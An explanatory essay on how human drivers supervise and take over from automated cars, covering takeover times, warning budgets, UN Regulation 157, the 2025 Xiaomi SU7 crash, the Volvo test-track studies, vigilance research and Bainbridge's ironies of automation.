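The 5.1-second threshold comes from the earlier motorway example. At 108 km/h, a 7-second warning comes 210 metres before the obstacle. The car needs 56 metres to stop, so the driver has 154 metres, or 5.1 seconds, to start braking. A 10-second warning comes 300 metres before the obstacle and leaves the driver 8.1 seconds.

A plausible slow driver would first steer 6.3 seconds after the warning, two standard deviations later than the average in Gold and colleagues' 7-second group (3.65 + 2 × 1.33). Perhaps one driver in 30 or 40 would be that slow. The table shows what happens if each driver relies on braking alone to avoid the obstacle. It ignores the delay in the brakes and any braking by the car itself.

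| Driver | Distance covered before acting | Result with a 7-second warning | Result with a 10-second warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of Zhang and colleagues (2.72 s) | 82 m | Stops 72 m short | Stops 162 m short |
| Slow driver in an emergency (6.3 s) | 189 m | Hits the obstacle at about 85 km/h | Stops 55 m short |
| Slowest driver of Eriksson and Stanton (25.7 s) | 771 m | Hits it at 108 km/h | Hits it at 108 km/h |

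The last row shows how the wrong data can mislead, since that driver had no emergency and would surely have moved faster in one. But some people in real cars will be slower than any volunteer because they are asleep or drunk. Zhang and colleagues suggest that accidents may come from takeover times beyond the 99.999th percentile, the slowest one in 100,000, which an experiment with 30 people can't measure. In at least two of the experiments, some participants never responded at all, and the published averages leave them out.

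### After the first touch of the controls

Takeover time ends at the driver's first input, when most of the work of taking over may still remain. A driver who brakes hard after one second without checking the mirror has a short takeover time but may cause a rear-end collision. Drivers also tend to respond faster when danger is close, so across many experiments a fast response can be a sign of a dangerous situation. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers under time pressure or mental load reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

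Some drivers also have trouble after their first input. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a 2024 paper, describes an earlier experiment in which some people pressed the brake but could do nothing else to prevent a collision. The paper treats the return to normal driving as a separate phase, called stabilisation. It also mentions researchers who found that this phase was so difficult for drivers in some cases that they recommend stopping the car automatically, without asking the driver to take over.

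The often-repeated figure of 40 seconds for this recovery comes from *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014). The researchers, at the University of Leeds, studied experienced drivers in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph. The automation switched off after every six minutes on one trip, and on another whenever the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds or more. The driver then steered by hand for at least a minute while the researchers measured, in five-second blocks, gaze, lane position and small steering corrections.

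Drivers made few steering corrections in the first 10 seconds. They then overcorrected for another 10 to 15 seconds, and their steering settled only after about 35 to 40 seconds. When the automation had switched off because they were looking away, their gaze also stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds. When it had switched off after the predictable six-minute interval, their gaze was steadier from the start. The paper's participant numbers are inconsistent (46 drivers minus 12 with missing data is 34, not the 37 it gives), but the change over time appears in several of its measures.

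At 70 mph, a car travels about 1.25 kilometres in forty seconds. The driver isn't necessarily helpless for that whole distance, since the handovers that Merat and colleagues analysed involved no obstacle and nobody crashed because of unsteady steering. The danger is that a second problem may soon follow the first. A driver who has just swerved round a wreck may have to deal with a lorry merging from the right while still overcorrecting the steering and looking in the wrong places. Many experiments don't capture this danger because they stop measuring at the driver's first input.

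### Fitting the warning to the driver

If people differ so much, a single warning time will be too short for some and needlessly long for others. Liang and colleagues found that researchers recommend warning times from 5 to 15 seconds. Critics of the popular choice, 7 seconds, report that drivers who take over that quickly know too little about their surroundings, or that most drivers in real traffic would need longer.

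A longer warning is not always better, though, because a driver who gets a request long before any visible reason for it may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. The right warning time also depends on speed. One experiment found 7 seconds about right between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. Preferences vary even more widely, and elderly participants in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15.

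Liang and colleagues propose that the car should estimate how long this particular driver will take and add a safety margin:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The prediction could use the state of the traffic, where the driver is looking and whether their hands are free. The evidence is strongest for the last two. Heart rate and similar signals are less reliable. The buffer is the time needed for the manoeuvre, plus an allowance for a wrong prediction. Across the experiments that Liang and colleagues compared, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, and the recommended time budgets were an average of 6.00 seconds longer, or about 8.7 seconds in total. In one experiment, 4 seconds was the smallest buffer that kept collisions below the researchers' chosen limit.

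The formula is sensible but has two weaknesses. First, if the car predicts an average time for a driver who turns out to be slow, the buffer has to cover the whole error, so a system that is right about most people may still fail those most likely to crash. Second, a car can't give 15 seconds of warning if its sensors detect the obstacle 7 seconds away. It can give that much warning for a motorway exit or mapped roadworks, which it knows about in advance, but for an unexpected obstacle it has to gain time by slowing down. If the car in the motorway example had already slowed to 72 km/h, the same 210 metres would take 10.5 seconds to cover instead of 7.

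Some researchers are testing much longer warnings for people who have been asleep. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a 2025 simulator study, the driver's seat reclined automatically to 45 degrees and the car told some drivers that they could sleep. To hand over control, the car raised the backrest, played a spoken instruction and repeated a tone every five seconds for 25 seconds, then sounded it continuously for another five. If the driver had not responded after 30 seconds, the car stopped. At 108 km/h, a car would travel 900 metres in that time, and one that can drive itself safely that far after starting the warning is close to not needing a driver.

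### Request, wait, stop

UN Regulation No. 157, an international standard for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, requires a similar sequence. Amendments in 2022 raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h. The car first issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, and keeps driving while it waits. Within 4 seconds it must make the warning more insistent and add something the driver can feel, such as a vibration. If the driver does not take over, the car begins an automatic stop, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It slows down with its hazard lights on and is meant to brake no harder than 4 m/s². If there is a severe fault, the car may begin the stop at once.

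At 108 km/h, a car that waits 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² travels 300 metres while waiting and another 112 metres while stopping. That works for a planned exit if the request comes early enough, but not for a wreck 150 metres ahead. The regulation therefore requires the car to deal with an imminent collision itself, by braking hard if necessary. In the Munich simulator, by contrast, the volunteer had to avoid the wreck. The 10 seconds are the minimum time the car must wait for its user before it starts to stop on its own, and a hazard can still appear less than 10 seconds away.

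The Level 3 cars sold in Germany had speed limits that made it easier to give drivers time to take over. In 10 seconds, a car covers 264 metres at 95 km/h, the top speed of Mercedes's system, and 167 metres at 60 km/h, the limit for BMW's. Neither maker still offers such a system in its current flagship.

### A warning that came too late

Warnings in supervised cars can come far later than those in the laboratory. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, published in 2025, tested two real cars in situations where their steering systems reached their limits and let them drift out of the lane. On average, one car warned the driver 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane and the other 0.47 seconds before. Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times, and the fastest was 0.69 seconds. A driver who relied on the alarm in either car would almost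 certainly have reacted after the car had left its lane.

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7, a Chinese electric car, hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province and caught fire. Shen, reporting for the Chinese news site Jiemian, writes that three university students died and that Tongling city authorities set up a special investigation team. Roadworks had closed the car's lane and diverted traffic onto the opposite side. The car was running Navigate on Autopilot, a driver-assistance function that left the driver responsible for watching the road. Xiaomi gave the police a log of the final seconds and also published it. Gizmochina (2025) reproduces the log.

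| Time | Event in Xiaomi's log |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Assisted driving begins; the car is travelling at 116 km/h |
| 22:44:24 | The car detects an obstacle, issues a warning and begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes control, turns the wheel 22 degrees left and brakes at 31% |
| 22:44:26 | The driver steers 1 degree right and brakes at 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier at about 97 km/h |

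Carscoops, a car-news site, gives the same sequence and quotes the warning as "Obstacle ahead", but it doesn't independently confirm the timeline because both accounts rely on Xiaomi's data. Xiaomi also said the car had issued earlier alerts because the driver did not seem to be holding the wheel, according to Fortune (2025).

By Xiaomi's account, this driver reacted quickly. The log records an input about one second after the warning, compared with a mean of 2.72 seconds in the simulators. Whether anyone could have stopped in time depends on how long before the collision the warning came, which the log does not establish exactly. According to the Chinese newspaper Global Times, it came 2 to 4 seconds before. At 116 km/h, a car travels between 64 and 129 metres in that time, and hard braking on a dry road takes about 65 metres. A driver who braked fully after one second could have stopped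 if the warning came 4 seconds before the collision, but would still have hit the barrier at about 82 km/h if it came only 2 seconds before.

The recorded driver pressed the brake only about a third of the way while steering at night through a road layout that had just changed. Gold and colleagues' volunteers had more time, an empty lane beside them and no real danger, and some of them still chose badly. A driver who took the average 2.72 seconds to take over would have hit the barrier even with full braking. With a 4-second warning, the car would have hit it at about 70 km/h, and with a 2-second warning, it would have crashed before the driver touched the controls.

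## Noticing a mistake when the car gives no warning

A driver who gets a takeover request at least knows that something is wrong. In a silent failure, the driver has to work that out from the road and the car's movements. The car may have followed the wrong lane marking or failed to detect a stopped lorry while still driving as smoothly as before. The driver uses part of the time budget deciding whether the first sign of trouble means anything. For a second or two, a car that is about to brake for a queue looks exactly like one that hasn't detected the queue. If the car has braked for the last thousand queues, the driver is likely to expect it to brake for this one too.

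Silent failures therefore test two premises of the driving-instructor comparison, visibility and competence.

### What shows before the car goes wrong

Driving instructors and examiners can often tell from a learner's gaze that a mistake is coming. A learner who nears a junction with a foot still on the accelerator probably isn't planning to stop, and one who is unsure usually slows down. When software fails to detect a cyclist, the car doesn't slow down as an unsure learner would, so its supervisor usually has only its path and speed to go on.

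Path and speed are also harder to judge for someone who isn't driving. People who steer can predict where the car will go from what their own hands are doing. According to *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving*, automation removes that signal and leaves people less certain of the car's course. In the simulator experiment reported in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later with Level 2 automation than when driving manually, and had a shorter time to collision. Most manual drivers responded to hazards proactively.

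### Looking straight at the object

Researchers at Volvo Cars tested how drivers respond when the sign of trouble is impossible to overlook. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In two of them, 76 drivers supervised a car that seemed to drive itself almost perfectly, with the help of a hidden driver in the back seat. The researchers had told the drivers that the system had limits and might not deal with an object in the lane, in which case they would have to steer or brake.

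In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), the test car followed another vehicle for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. Then, as the test car came over a crest, an inflatable car or a garbage bag became visible in the lane about 11 seconds ahead. The vehicle in front hid the object again when it was about 8 seconds away, then swerved aside to reveal it at about 3 seconds, or 60 metres. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

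Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object even though they were looking at it. They had time to avoid it. A car braking hard from 70 km/h needs about 24 metres to stop, so a driver who began braking within 1.9 seconds of the second sighting would have stopped before reaching the object. None of the 21 braked. About half never steered, and a third never put a hand on the wheel.

Most drivers noticed the object early, typically showing surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching it, whether or not they trusted the car. Drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation typically began to steer 1.1 seconds before the object, while those who reported low trust began at 1.9 seconds. All 21 crashes were among the 46 high-trust drivers, and none of the 26 low-trust drivers crashed. Nearly all of those who crashed said later that they had expected the car to act.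 The researchers asked about trust only after the event, so the crash may have influenced the answers. But expecting the car to act would also explain why people watched an obstacle for seconds without doing anything.

Holding the wheel made no detectable difference to whether drivers crashed. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on it crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who didn't have to. Driver monitoring can check a driver's hands and eyes, but the drivers who crashed had wrongly predicted what the car would do.

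The Volvo experiments had no group driving by hand, so the 28% could partly reflect the difficulty of the manoeuvre. Wiggerich ran a similar test with a manual-driving group at Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, described in *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments*. Twenty people used Tesla's Autopilot at up to 60 km/h and 19 drove the same car manually. After half an hour, the vehicle ahead swerved around a dummy car. Three Autopilot drivers and no manual drivers hit the dummy car, but the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance.

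The near misses are stronger evidence. The lowest time to collision averaged 1.26 seconds with Autopilot and 3.79 seconds without it. Half the Autopilot drivers came within one second of hitting the dummy, while none of the manual drivers did. Some of this difference may come from following distance, because Autopilot was on its closest setting and the manual drivers chose their own gap.

A warning changed the result at the Volvo track. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, repeated the inflatable-car event with 33 drivers who had been free to read or use a phone. The car asked them to take over 9 or 18 seconds before the obstacle, and none of them crashed. Another 15 drivers used only adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead but leaves the steering to the driver. They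 got no takeover request and didn't crash either.

All 48 were Volvo employees, so the groups in the two studies may differ in other ways. Even so, people allowed to look away did better than those the researchers had reminded to watch the road. The warned drivers had to press two buttons to take control, and by the time the obstacle reappeared they knew avoiding it was their job. Those supervising the near-perfect car had the same view of the obstacle, but many were waiting for the car to do something.

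Pipkorn and colleagues compare this with an earlier experiment in which adaptive cruise control failed without warning to brake for a slowing vehicle. Drivers using it braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for traffic, so they had no reason to wait for the car to brake.

If drivers wait because they don't know what the car has detected, a display might help. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 drivers in a simulator. Some drivers saw coloured boxes on the windscreen around everything the car had detected, some saw a green line showing its planned path for the next 3 to 5 seconds, some saw both and some saw neither. In a silent failure, a pedestrian might have no box, or the green line might run straight through them. The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, and the analysis suggests that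 better awareness led to better takeovers. The green line increased trust the most, but that is a doubtful benefit because the drivers who crashed at the Volvo track had trusted the car.

With these displays, the driver still has to notice that a box is missing. That is harder on a busy street with thirty boxes than on a simulated road, especially for someone who hasn't just seen several failures in one session. A missing box also doesn't help the driver while the pedestrian is still hidden behind a parked van, as in one of the scenarios.

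### A drift out of the lane

A car starting to leave its lane is harder to notice than an object in the road, and the driver often has less time to react. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide, with 0.9 metres of clearance on each side. If it starts drifting sideways at 1 metre per second, its side reaches the line in 0.9 seconds.

The driver has to act sooner than that, because a correction takes time to work. If steering back reduces the sideways speed by 2 metres per second every second, the car needs half a second to stop drifting and moves another 0.25 metres meanwhile, so the correction must begin within 0.65 seconds. The table shows the same calculation for slower drifts and gives the angle between the car and its lane at 108 km/h.

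| Sideways speed | Angle to the lane at 108 km/h | Time until the car's side reaches the line | Latest start of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1.9° | 0.9 s | 0.65 s |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.0° | 1.8 s | 1.7 s |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.5° | 3.6 s | 3.5 s |

In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) conclude from earlier work that people in the laboratory seem to need 1 to 2 seconds to respond to a silent steering failure, even when the need to steer is fairly obvious. In the fastest drift in the table, a driver who responds after 1 second ends up 0.35 metres over the line, and one who responds after 2 seconds ends up 1.35 metres over it. This may be harmless if the next lane is empty, but even an attentive driver will probably hit a lorry or concrete barrier alongside.

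Slower drifts allow more time but are harder to notice. In their own simulator experiment, Mole and colleagues added steering errors of various sizes while the car drove itself round a bend. People responded more slowly and less consistently to small errors than to large ones. The researchers used these results to build a statistical model, which predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. Their volunteers also had an advantage over ordinary owners because every 15-second trial contained an error, although some were tiny.

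Other simulator experiments have found high failure rates. DEKRA's *Automated driving* describes tests that the German vehicle-inspection company ran with Dresden University of Technology. Depending on the scenario, between 24% and 61% of people with no other task failed to take over successfully after a fault that gave no warning. Among people using a tablet, between 58% and 89% failed. Even without the tablet, more than 30% failed when the car drifted out of its lane. In an experiment cited by *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), 75% of participants could not keep the car in its lane after the automation switched off without warning.

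These rates look much worse than the average delay of 0.58 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found when there was no takeover request. But average takeover times leave out people who never respond, and half a second matters far more in a 0.9-second drift than when a wreck is 7 seconds away. In simulator experiments that compare the same event with and without an alert, drivers who get no alert also manoeuvre more sharply and come closer to a collision.

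A simulator may exaggerate these failures because people know they can't be hurt. It may also lack the motion that guides drivers in a real car, as Pipkorn (2022) notes in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*. Someone in a real car might feel a sudden drift before seeing it. Hands on the wheel may also help more here than they did with the garbage bag, since a driver who feels the wheel jerk can resist it by reflex.

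### Takeovers on real roads

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses recordings of 16,446 takeovers in ordinary traffic, by 364 drivers in 99 car models. The recordings come from equipment based on openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners can add to their cars. Openpilot was driving in about a third of the clips, and in the rest it recorded the car's factory-installed system. Each clip covers the 10 seconds before and after the automation switched off.

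About 60% of the clips showed routine takeovers, with a turn, a lane change or a stop for something like a red light. Wang and Zhou removed these, reviewed the rest by hand and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the car was staying in its lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6% of those that involved braking or steering, the driver acted while the car was still under automated control.

This order is weak evidence that drivers notice trouble early. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds and partly depends on how each system works. Pressing the brake usually switches the system off, so the braking comes first. A driver who cancels the system with a button and then brakes would count among the other third, even if they noticed the problem just as soon. Neither figure measures how long the problem had been visible before the driver acted.

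Wang and Zhou also looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than it had in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

Time to collision can fall after a takeover even when the driver does everything right, so the fall doesn't by itself show that taking over made things worse. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind a slower vehicle and closing at 10 metres per second, which gives a time to collision of 3 seconds. Its driver brakes so that the closing speed falls by 2 metres per second every second. The gap stops shrinking after 5 seconds, with 5 metres left, but before then the time to collision drops to about 2.2 seconds.

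Wang and Zhou's formula explains why. Time to collision starts to rise only when the closing speed is falling at a rate greater than

(closing speed)² ÷ gap

which is 10² ÷ 30, or 3.3 m/s², at the start of this example. Avoiding the crash takes only half of that, about 1.7 m/s². A driver who brakes hard enough to stay safe can therefore still see the time to collision fall for a while. What the 78.5% does show is that the danger often peaks after the person has taken control, so a takeover that looks complete in the car's log may still have its riskiest second to come.

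Few of the recorded takeovers were close calls. In a screening for dangerous events, 142 of the 3,662 takeovers with usable measurements had a time to collision below 2 seconds after the driver took over. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 takeovers flagged by this and other warning signs, and in 323 of them the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those 323, the video showed a vehicle that was missing from the recorded sensor data, appeared there late or didn't match it. These may be cases on real roads where the car's perception failed without warning. The recording may also have been at fault, since Wang and Zhou could not see which vehicle the factory system was tracking.

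The dataset can't show how often drivers fail to take over when they should, because it includes only takeovers that happened. Drivers like the 21 who hit the object on Volvo's track would mostly be missing from it. It also leaves out the driving between takeovers, which is needed to calculate how often a supervisor has to intervene. And people who install openpilot are probably more interested in the technology, and know more about its faults, than the average buyer.

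### Stepping in too late or for nothing

Drivers who know they must intervene still have to decide when. In a 2026 simulator experiment, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, the car headed for a side collision with a motorcycle without giving any warning, and the researchers had told drivers to intervene "when it behaves unsafely". Drivers who act at the first doubt will rarely be too late, but they will often interrupt a car that was driving safely. Waiting to be sure reduces these needless interventions but makes late ones more common.

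Deciding whether to step in is awkward, as an invented example shows. Suppose a car fails to brake for 1 in 10,000 slower vehicles, and brakes later than its driver would in 1% of the approaches it handles safely. In a million approaches, the driver would see the car not braking when expected about 10,100 times. Only 100 of those would be real failures, so a driver who stepped in every time would be right about once in 100.

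Waiting half a second might help the driver tell unsafe approaches from safe ones. If only 0.1% of the safe approaches still look wrong by then, a driver who brakes would be right to do so about one time in 11. But at 108 km/h the car travels another 15 metres in that time, so the driver has to brake harder.

On these numbers, stepping in at the first sign is worthwhile if a crash is more than about 100 times as bad as a needless intervention, even though 99 out of 100 interventions would be needless. A light touch of the brake on an empty road easily meets that standard, but an emergency stop in dense traffic may not. If another car is following one second behind at 108 km/h, and its driver brakes just as hard but 1.5 seconds later, it hits the supervised car with a speed difference of about 43 km/h. Braking at 2 m/s² for one second would shorten the gap by only about 2 metres before that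 driver reacted. Waiting therefore makes a needless intervention less likely, but more dangerous if it happens.

Drivers seem to judge the car by their own driving habits. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to what people did after takeovers, and checked whether the automated car had been closing on the vehicle ahead more urgently than the model predicted. The greater the excess, the more likely drivers were to switch off the automation in the next quarter of a second, although the excess added little to predictions based on speed and distance. Some of these drivers may have caught a failure, while others may just have disliked a car that brakes later than they do. The recordings can't show what the car would have done if they hadn't taken over.

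Drivers sometimes switch the system off by accident. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver said that if the car jerks the wheel while your hands are on it, you automatically disengage the system. Another found it hard not to switch Autopilot off while trying to prove that their hands were on the wheel. If the driver doesn't notice the disengagement, neither the driver nor the system is steering the car.

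A supervising driver who is unsure whether the car has made a mistake usually can't test it with a light press on the brake, because that tends to switch the system off. They can instead move a foot over the brake without pressing it, which leaves the system on and lets them brake sooner if the car has failed.

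## Staying attentive when the car is nearly always right

The driving-instructor comparison assumes that the supervisor is paying attention when the car makes a mistake. The drivers on Volvo's test track had supervised a near-perfect car for only half an hour when the obstacle appeared, and they knew that researchers were studying them. An owner may have had six months of trouble-free driving, with nobody watching and a phone within reach. Decades before any car could steer itself, psychologists had reasons to doubt that a supervisor would stay attentive, but their experiments also show when people do keep watching.

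### Half an hour at the clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, which showed up as small blips. Although the observers were well trained and had good reason to care, they missed more blips the longer they had been on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

In Norman Mackworth's Clock Test, published in 1948, volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that. Later researchers found a similar decline, called the vigilance decrement, in many other tasks. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

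Supervising a self-driving car involves most of the conditions that make watching harder. The car's errors are rare, come at irregular intervals, can appear in several places and last only a moment. People detect fewer signals, and respond more slowly, when signals are rare, and they also do worse under each of the other three conditions.

Drowsiness explains only part of the decline. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell a signal from everything else, called sensitivity, from how much evidence they want before they report one, called the criterion. The measure of sensitivity is

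d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Suppose an observer with a d′ of 3 detects 93% of signals and raises a false alarm at 7% of other events. If the observer becomes more cautious but sees just as well, false alarms might fall to 0.6% while detections fall to 69%. The observer now misses 31% of signals instead of 7%, with no loss of sensitivity.

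In many vigilance experiments, the criterion changes like this while sensitivity stays the same, because people learn how rare the signals are and become less willing to report one. Something similar may have happened to the Volvo drivers who saw the obstacle and waited for the car to deal with it, in which case being more alert would not have helped them.

Experienced drivers may find it easier to stay attentive on the road than volunteers did in the Clock Test, because they have had more practice. In an experiment described in the same review, volunteers practised a detection task for hundreds of trials until it took little effort, and their performance then stayed steady throughout the session. An experienced driver probably notices brake lights with similarly little effort. But few drivers have practised noticing when their own car fails to respond to those lights.

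### Reliable machines and competing tasks

Mackworth's volunteers had no automation to rely on. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The volunteers steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant at a high or low level for some volunteers and alternated between the two every 10 minutes for others.

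After about 20 minutes, the people whose routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures. Some of them had a consistently poor routine, so the group may have relaxed as much because the routine was predictable as because it was good.

The over-reliance disappeared when the volunteers had nothing to do except monitor the system, and they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, likewise reports that this kind of complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. That is encouraging for a driver who really does nothing but monitor the car.

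Even people who have nothing to do but monitor can become less likely to notice a failure as time passes. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) describes an experiment in which the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. More people noticed the failure when it came in the first 10 minutes than in the last 10, whether they had several complex tasks or one simple task. People with a single, more complex task did equally well early and late.

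Supervising the car on a quiet motorway is probably like the simple task, and supervising it while answering messages is like the several complex tasks. Supervising it in city traffic with the phone put away may be closest to the condition in which people kept watching. Laboratory tasks on a 1990s computer can't establish this for cars, but they suggest that both boredom and distraction matter.

People can supervise an automated car well, at least for the length of an experiment. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) points to experiments in which automated driving improved people's awareness of the traffic. This can happen when drivers have a reason to stay attentive, probably because they no longer have to steer and can use the spare effort to look around. Driverless Future's 2013 essay *Supervising autonomous cars on autopilot* therefore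 goes too far when it claims that after many uneventful miles "a normal human will no longer pay attention. Period!" But an owner has to supervise on every commute, without an experimenter to give them a reason to stay attentive.

### The work that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why these problems may get worse as machines improve. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers often regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much of the job as they can. The operator is left with the tasks they couldn't automate, plus checking that the automation works.

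Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, argued that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for rare faults for more than about half an hour. An alarm therefore has to detect the faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. The operator also can't check each decision as the computer makes it, because the computer works faster and takes more into account. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

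Taking over is also difficult because manual skills fade without use, especially judging when and how much to correct. An unpractised operator may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth. The operator has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. The operator also needs to know what has been happening. A driver who looks up from a phone has a second or two to work this out, whereas manual operators in some plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

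The argument that automation erodes manual skill has the least support. De Winter and colleagues found little experimental evidence for it, partly because testing it would require keeping one group from practising for a long time. They describe an older laboratory experiment in which people learned to keep a model plane level, then returned to the task after one or two years. In their first 15 minutes back, they did worse than when they had stopped. Most owners of supervised cars learned to drive manually and still do on some trips, so they may not have lost much skill yet. Bainbridge worried about the next generation of plant operators, who would never have run the process manually, and drivers who learn in highly automated cars could have the same problem.

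She wrote that manual shutdown is workable if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong. Most of the car errors that matter, however, develop within seconds. In her view, if a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, the response must be automatic. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

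Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a good controller can hide a growing problem by compensating for it. For example, a car might keep perfectly to its lane by steering against a crosswind, and its driver would have no sign of trouble until the car could steer no harder.

One alternative to having people supervise the car is to keep them steering. In haptic shared control, the steering wheel applies a guiding force while the driver still steers. De Winter and colleagues are divided on whether this is better than handing control back and forth. One of them argues that sharing control keeps drivers involved enough to catch errors, while another argues that handing it back and forth is the more promising route to safer roads. They agree that sharing control works better in moderately complex surroundings and handing it back and forth works better in simple ones.

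### How long a supervisor waits for a mistake

British driving examiners physically intervene about once every 8 tests. Each test includes about 30 minutes of driving, so they step in about once every 4 hours on the road. A Google test car needed a safety driver's help once every 80,000 miles, according to a figure cited in Templeton's essay. At an average of 25 mph, that is once every 3,200 hours, or 800 times as rare as the examiners' interventions. A safety driver who spent 30 hours a week at the wheel would need to step in about once every two years.

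How often test drivers have to intervene depends heavily on what counts as an intervention. According to Fortune (2016), Google reported 69 times when test drivers took control for safety reasons. The company replayed them in a simulator and concluded that the car would have touched something in 13. Five of those 13 happened during 370,000 miles of driving in 2015, or one every 74,000 miles. The intervals are much shorter if every switch to manual driving counts. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google's self-driving cars still need humans, says company report* gives one switch every 785 miles at the start of the reporting period and one every 5,318 miles at the end.

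| What the supervisor did | Average distance | Time at 25 mph | Compared with an examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner intervened physically, 2022 | – | 4 hours | – |
| Helped an Uber test car, as reported by 2018 | 13 miles | 31 minutes | 8 times as often |
| Took control of a Google car for any reason, early figure | 785 miles | 31 hours | 8 times as rare |
| Took control of a Google car for any reason, later figure | 5,318 miles | 213 hours | 53 times as rare |
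| Prevented a contact in a Google car, 2015 | 74,000 miles | 2,960 hours | 740 times as rare |
| Gave a Google car "true help", cited by Templeton | 80,000 miles | 3,200 hours | 800 times as rare |

All the mileages are historical and come from test cars that are no longer state of the art. The comparison is also rough, because many of an examiner's interventions prevent no collision. They are therefore more common than the contacts Google counted, but more serious than a routine switch to manual driving. A fair ratio for Google's cars in 2015 is probably between 50 and 800. Even at the low end, a safety driver working eight hours a day would wait more than a week for something an examiner sees about every four hours.

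The vigilance experiments show that people do worse as signals become rarer. They don't show how much worse people do when a signal comes once in two years, because none of them lasted anywhere near that long.

Templeton suspects there is a "valley of danger", in which a car is good enough to make its supervisor inattentive but not good enough to drive without one. Ordinary cruise control is outside the valley because it needs an adjustment every few miles, so drivers stay alert and rarely forget to brake. An excellent car is also outside it, since it needs no supervisor. Making the car's errors ten times rarer does not help if its supervisor becomes more than ten times as likely to miss them.

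Nobody has measured where the valley begins. Templeton wondered whether Uber's test cars were in it when one of them killed a pedestrian. But if the cars needed help every 13 miles, their drivers had to step in more often than a driving examiner does. Either most of those interventions were routine and did little to keep the drivers alert, or the valley begins with much worse cars than the word "good" implies.

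Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a system that failed on purpose, so it might be better to use fake errors in training than on the road. In several experiments described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who had practised with frequent signals did better in later tests, even when signals had become rare. A simulator could give supervisors a year's worth of errors in an afternoon, though nobody knows how long the benefit would last.

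### Google's commuters

In autumn 2012, Google lent automated Lexus cars to employees who had volunteered to use them for the freeway part of their commute and didn't work on its self-driving car project, according to *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) by Waymo, the company that grew out of the project. The volunteers merged onto the freeway, settled into a lane and switched the system on. They had signed a promise to pay attention the whole time, and they knew they were on camera.

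The drivers liked the cars. One woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But the drivers soon stopped watching the road, and one man turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone.

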